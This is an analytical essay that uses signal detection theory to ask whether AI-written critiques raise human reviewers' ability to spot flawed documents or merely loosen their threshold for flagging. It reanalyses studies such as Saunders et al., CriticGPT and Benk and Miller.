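Suppose rater A starts reading AI critiques and catches 80% of planted errors instead of 60%. If the critiques only made A more willing to flag things, A's false-alarm rate should rise from 10% to about 24%, like rater B's. If they helped A tell flawed documents from sound ones, the rate should stay near 10%, like rater C's. If they did both, it should fall in between.

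To distinguish higher sensitivity from a looser criterion, a trial needs clean documents, a comparison group that works without critiques, and some critiques that are wrong. Without the wrong critiques, a reviewer could do well by agreeing with everything.

| Document and critique | If the criterion loosens | If critiques help reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed; the critique names the planted error | More flags | More flags |
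| Flawed; the critique makes only a false complaint | More flags, often for the wrong reason | Little change |
| Clean; the critique makes a false complaint | More flags | Little change |

Most studies have tested people mainly on flawed material with fairly good critiques, where the two predictions agree.

### One reviewer with two thresholds

An aided reviewer can also become more accurate without getting better at reading documents. Douer and Meyer model a person using an alarm system as having two thresholds, a low one when the alarm sounds and a high one when it does not.

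Suppose an AI critic complains about 70% of flawed documents and 30% of clean ones, and A treats each complaint as a bare alarm. A complaint is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the document is flawed, while silence is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, times as likely. The best gap between A's two thresholds is the natural logarithm of 2.33/0.43 divided by A's d′, which comes to 1.1 standard deviations. If A places the thresholds evenly on either side of the old one, and A and the critic make their mistakes independently, the model predicts these results:

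| | Critic complains | Critic is silent | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 79% | 38% | 67% |
| Clean documents flagged | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.75 |

A's own sensitivity is still 1.53 in both of the first two columns. The overall figure is higher because the critic's complaints help identify which documents are flawed. If the critic complained about every document, its complaints would give A no such information, and lowering the threshold in response would only move A along the old curve, to flagging 79% of errors and 23% of clean documents.

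Unlike a bare alarm, a written critique names a passage and gives a reason that A can check. If checking helps, d′ should exceed 1.53 among the documents that the critic complained about. Researchers could test this by comparing aided and unaided reviewers on just those documents. For an editor who only wants better reviews, the rise to 1.75 is a gain whatever its source. But it doesn't show that A can catch the critic's mistakes, which matters if A's job is to supervise the critic.

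Douer and Meyer tested how well people use such alarms. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a "defective" batch, whose rectangles were longer on average than those in the other batch. A red or green light showed them an automatic system's verdict. The experimenters set the students' sensitivity by choosing how much the two batches overlapped in length.

| Person's d′, as designed | System's d′ | Best possible d′ with the system | Observed d′ with the system |
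|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

People moved their thresholds in the right direction but usually not far enough. Those with a d′ of 1.0 and the accurate system kept their thresholds 2.0 apart, but the best gap was 3.9. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Everyone in this experiment worked with a light, so the gain over unaided performance is uncertain.

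### Eight suggested criticisms

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence that critiques help people find errors. Labelers at OpenAI read a summary of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. In the aided condition, they also saw eight criticisms from a language model, minus any duplicates, and could adopt one by clicking a button. Some summaries were honest attempts by people or the model. Others were written by a person who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to detect. That person later judged whether the labelers had found the flaw and whether each of their criticisms was valid.

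| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Unaided labelers wrote 0.62 valid criticisms per summary, which made up 73% of their total, so they wrote 0.85 criticisms per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid. Aided labelers wrote 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, or 71% of their total, so they wrote 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid. With aid, valid criticisms rose by 55% and invalid ones by about 70%.

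Much of the higher catch rate could come from the larger number of criticisms. If all unaided criticisms were equally likely to name the intended flaw, each had about a 31% chance of doing so. Writing 1.35 such criticisms instead of 0.85 would raise the catch rate from 27% to 39%. The observed rate of 45% has a standard error of five points, so the rest of the gain may be sampling error.

The steady share of valid criticisms gives some support to the view that AI critiques raise sensitivity. About 68% of the additional criticisms were valid, whereas people who only lowered their threshold would be expected to add weaker ones. But unaided labelers wrote fewer than one criticism per summary, and they may have noticed flaws that they did not bother to write up. Aided labelers could insert a finished criticism with a button, which makes reporting easier, and they edited only 15% of the criticisms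 they adopted. They also reported more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones.

Since every misleading summary had a flaw, these results give no false-alarm rate per document. The summaries that the model wrote honestly may have included sound ones, but nobody established which. Labelers criticised 54% of them without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Suppose that 80 of 100 such summaries were flawed. Either explanation could then produce the observed totals:

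| | Flawed summaries criticised (of 80) | Sound summaries criticised (of 20) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 52 | 2 | 1.67 |
| With help, if only sensitivity improved | 76 | 2 | 2.93 |
| With help, if only the criterion loosened | 71 | 7 | 1.60 |

The two aided rows differ by five summaries in each column but have very different implications. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that labelers sometimes accepted invalid criticisms. They asked the writers which flaws were intended and confirmed that labelers found more real problems, but this could not show how labelers would treat a sound summary accompanied by eight criticisms. The researchers could have used the model's criticisms to test this, because they made it criticise even perfect summaries.

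### People who edit an AI's critique

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a form that already contained the model's critique. The contractors often deleted some of the model's comments and less often added their own. On bugs that other contractors had already noticed, these human–AI teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone did. Raters preferred a team's critique to one written by a person alone in 60% of comparisons.

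Teams of contractors and CriticGPT were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and made fewer spurious complaints. The contractors must therefore have told some of CriticGPT's good comments from its bad ones, because deleting comments at random would have removed those about real bugs at the same rate as those about false ones.

Comparing human-AI teams with people alone shows whether AI helps people, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Both detection and spurious complaints rose with AI, which would also happen if contractors had simply become more willing to complain. McAleese and colleagues had a trade-off curve for the models but not for unaided people. Asking another group of contractors to write longer reviews without AI would provide one. If the teams found more bugs than that group with the same number of spurious complaints, a looser criterion could not explain the difference.

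### The "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data, mostly not involving code, that one contractor had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

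The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques quadrupled the number of serious flaws that reviewers found. Suppose CriticGPT criticised a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided reviewer would downgrade. Unaided reviewers would then downgrade 6 out of every 25 criticised answers, which is also 24%. The critiques could have produced this result purely by selecting answers, without changing anybody's judgement.

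At the other extreme, CriticGPT might have selected answers no better than at random, and reading the critiques might have caused the whole difference. Even then, nobody independently checked whether the downgraded answers deserved their lower ratings, so the reviewers might have been persuaded by false complaints. A fair test would take the answers that CriticGPT criticised, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and have experts decide which answers were flawed. It should also include some answers that CriticGPT passed.

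### Choosing between two programs

An experiment in an appendix to the CriticGPT paper comes closer to isolating sensitivity. McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming problems and, for each one, paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. They showed contractors both programs, with a critique of each, and asked which was correct. Contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

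This format, called forced choice, largely removes the criterion. One of the two programs is always wrong, so becoming more suspicious of both does not help a reviewer choose. If A has no preference for either position, the share of correct choices equals the area under A's ROC curve, which is 86%. An aid that made A as sensitive as C would raise this share to 93%, while one that only moved A's threshold to match B's would not change it.

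The critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. This result counts against the idea that any plausible critique will sharpen a reviewer's judgement, but we can learn little from it about critiques that identify the error. The researchers had to sample many attempts from ChatGPT to get correct solutions to such hard problems, yet they took only one critique of each program, from an early version of the critic without Force Sampling Beam Search. McAleese and colleagues say the critic could not spot the bugs, so its critiques could hardly help a reader learn which program was wrong. Repeating the test with a critic that finds, say, 70% of the bugs would be much more informative.

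### Telling good advice from bad

Reviewers also need to know when the critic is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate detection task, in which a hit means following correct advice and a false alarm means following incorrect advice. A high d′ means that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and a negative c means that they tend to accept advice of either kind.

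The model was applied to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of only 0.43.

Even so, advice improved accuracy, because it was right more often than it was wrong. Correct advice contradicted the person in 21% of all cases, and incorrect advice did so in 13%. People followed the correct contrary advice 34% of the time, which added about 7 percentage points to accuracy, and the incorrect contrary advice 20% of the time, which subtracted about 2.6. Accepting a random third of the contrary advice without evaluating it would have added nearly 3 points, and accepting all of it would have added 8, more than people actually gained. Higher accuracy with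 AI help is therefore poor evidence that people can judge the help they get.

Berger and colleagues propose asking a second person, who does not see the AI's answer, to settle each disagreement between the first person and the AI. This tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than for the people who saw the advice, but c falls from 0.63 for those people to −0.31 for the tiebreaker. On these pooled figures, the tiebreaker's main advantage was having no earlier answer to defend. The same arrangement could work for document review, but it would need a second reviewer for every document on which the first reviewer and the AI disagree. In the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases.

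Other researchers have planted errors in the advice itself. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low on the five-point scale. The teachers disagreed with 44% of the replacements, and with 10% of 80 scores that the researchers considered correct.

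*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports how people used suggestions on a harder set of cases, 122 items about which the AI had low confidence. The table restates all three results in terms of accepting advice, with d′ and c calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues (disagreements only) | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
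| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 77% | 61% | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| Dong and colleagues (advice not objected to) | 90% | 56% | 1.13 | −0.72 |

People in the first two studies were almost equally weak at judging advice, but they had opposite tendencies to accept it. Part of that contrast arises because Berger and colleagues left out cases where the person already agreed with the AI. The teachers did better, but the wrong scores they saw were far from the originals, and the researchers had kept only errors that a viewer could refute from the video. The teachers caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

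The planted scores that were too low are the most relevant to critiques, because they resemble invented complaints. The researchers had told the teachers to verify the AI's output, but the teachers objected to only 40% of these scores, compared with 51% of the scores that were too high. The gap between the two rates could be chance, since only 17 planted scores were too low and 9 were too high.

Teachers who did not object to a planted error usually did not adopt it either. The teachers revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the teachers' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues caution that no group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The person who set the reference scores had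 also read the AI's comments, and the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the references use only the experts' blind ratings. The teachers also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues count this as independent evidence of a benefit, but people who move towards the same advice will agree more even when it is wrong.

One example shows how a critique can supply information that a looser criterion can't. A video on cell division said that DNA replicates in prophase I, but it replicates earlier. All 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge it. The AI identified the mistake, whereas a teacher who had merely become more suspicious might have lowered the score without knowing what was wrong.

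### Experiments with an unaided group

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for a change in criterion. The study randomly assigned 290 people to five groups, one of which had no AI. Everyone judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and two of these also received explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. The last group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

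All three groups that received recommendations were more willing than the control group to say that the theme was present. Their criterion, c, was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with added exploration tools and 0.34 with an added explanation. Exploring evidence without a recommendation did not change c significantly (−0.09). Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

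If c fell by 0.34 while A's d′ stayed at 1.53, A would catch 72% of planted errors instead of 60%, but would also flag 17% of clean documents instead of 10%. A study that counted only catches would report a 12-point benefit.

However, Benk and Miller's experiment does not show that recommendations leave sensitivity unchanged, because any gain was likely to be small and each participant made only 20 judgments, so the study could easily have missed it. An AI with 70% accuracy has a d′ of about 1.05 if its mistakes are evenly divided. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, people with a d′ of 1.0 reached 1.1, out of a possible 1.3, when they used a similar system. Finding a theme in a word puzzle also differs from finding an error in a document. The AI's recommendations in Benk and Miller's experiment could favour either answer, whereas a critique nearly always argues that something is wrong. Critiques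 might therefore loosen the criterion more than those recommendations did, but the experiment did not test this.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their average criterion. The conclusion doesn't follow from similar averages, because it requires that recommendations shifted the criterion equally for people with more and less knowledge.

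Other experiments suggest that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims that an AI was unsure about. Showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing only the evidence the AI gathered, along with search results, improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). We would expect this pattern if the help improved people's judgement. A reviewer might likewise learn more from seeing two contradictory passages in a paper than from being told that the paper contradicts itself.

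On the low-confidence items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. This looks like the same pattern, but people accepted most of the AI's wrong suggestions. Accuracy may have held steady only because they would have got most of those items wrong without the AI.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared aided and unaided reviewers of default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. Aided reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than following its wrong ones hurt. But the AI alone was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement they checked. As the ten datasets showed, reviewers can gain from an assistant more accurate than they are even if they judge its advice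 poorly.

The results for code are less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code under three conditions: from scratch, starting from a ChatGPT review, or starting from an ideal review that identified all the important issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study, describing it as a controlled study with expert developers. The AI reviews led developers to find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They also redirected developers' attention and saved no time.

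Either a looser criterion or a critic that mostly points out minor problems would produce more minor complaints. The lack of extra serious findings is harder to reconcile with a general improvement in sensitivity. Redirected attention might even lower sensitivity to errors that the AI misses, because reviewers spend their time on the passages it mentions. Comparing aided and unaided reviewers on only the errors that the critic missed would reveal this drop. Overall catch rates can mask it because they also include the errors that the critic found.

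### Weighing the two explanations

A reviewer and critic together are likely to be more sensitive than the reviewer alone whenever the critic's complaints are informative and the reviewer gives them reasonable weight. The two-criterion model predicts this, and the accuracy gains across ten datasets are consistent with it. It is less certain that critiques also make people better at judging the material themselves. The best signs that they can come from the CriticGPT teams and the fact-checkers who saw only evidence, but the low d′ for judging advice suggests that any improvement is often small.

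AI critiques probably also loosen the criterion, since Benk and Miller found a looser one under random assignment and the results of Saunders and colleagues do not rule out a substantial shift. A single study could find both higher sensitivity and a looser criterion. There is no estimate of the size of either effect for people who review documents with AI critiques. None of these experiments reports how often such reviewers flag documents known to be clean, with and without critiques.

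Smaller benefits take larger trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 1.53 to 1.75, as in the two-threshold example, researchers would need about 1,500 judgments of flawed documents and 1,500 of clean ones in each group, even if all the judgments were independent. A hundred reviewers per group could provide these by judging 30 documents each. The 215 judgments of each kind calculated earlier would be enough to detect a rise as large as the difference between A and C.
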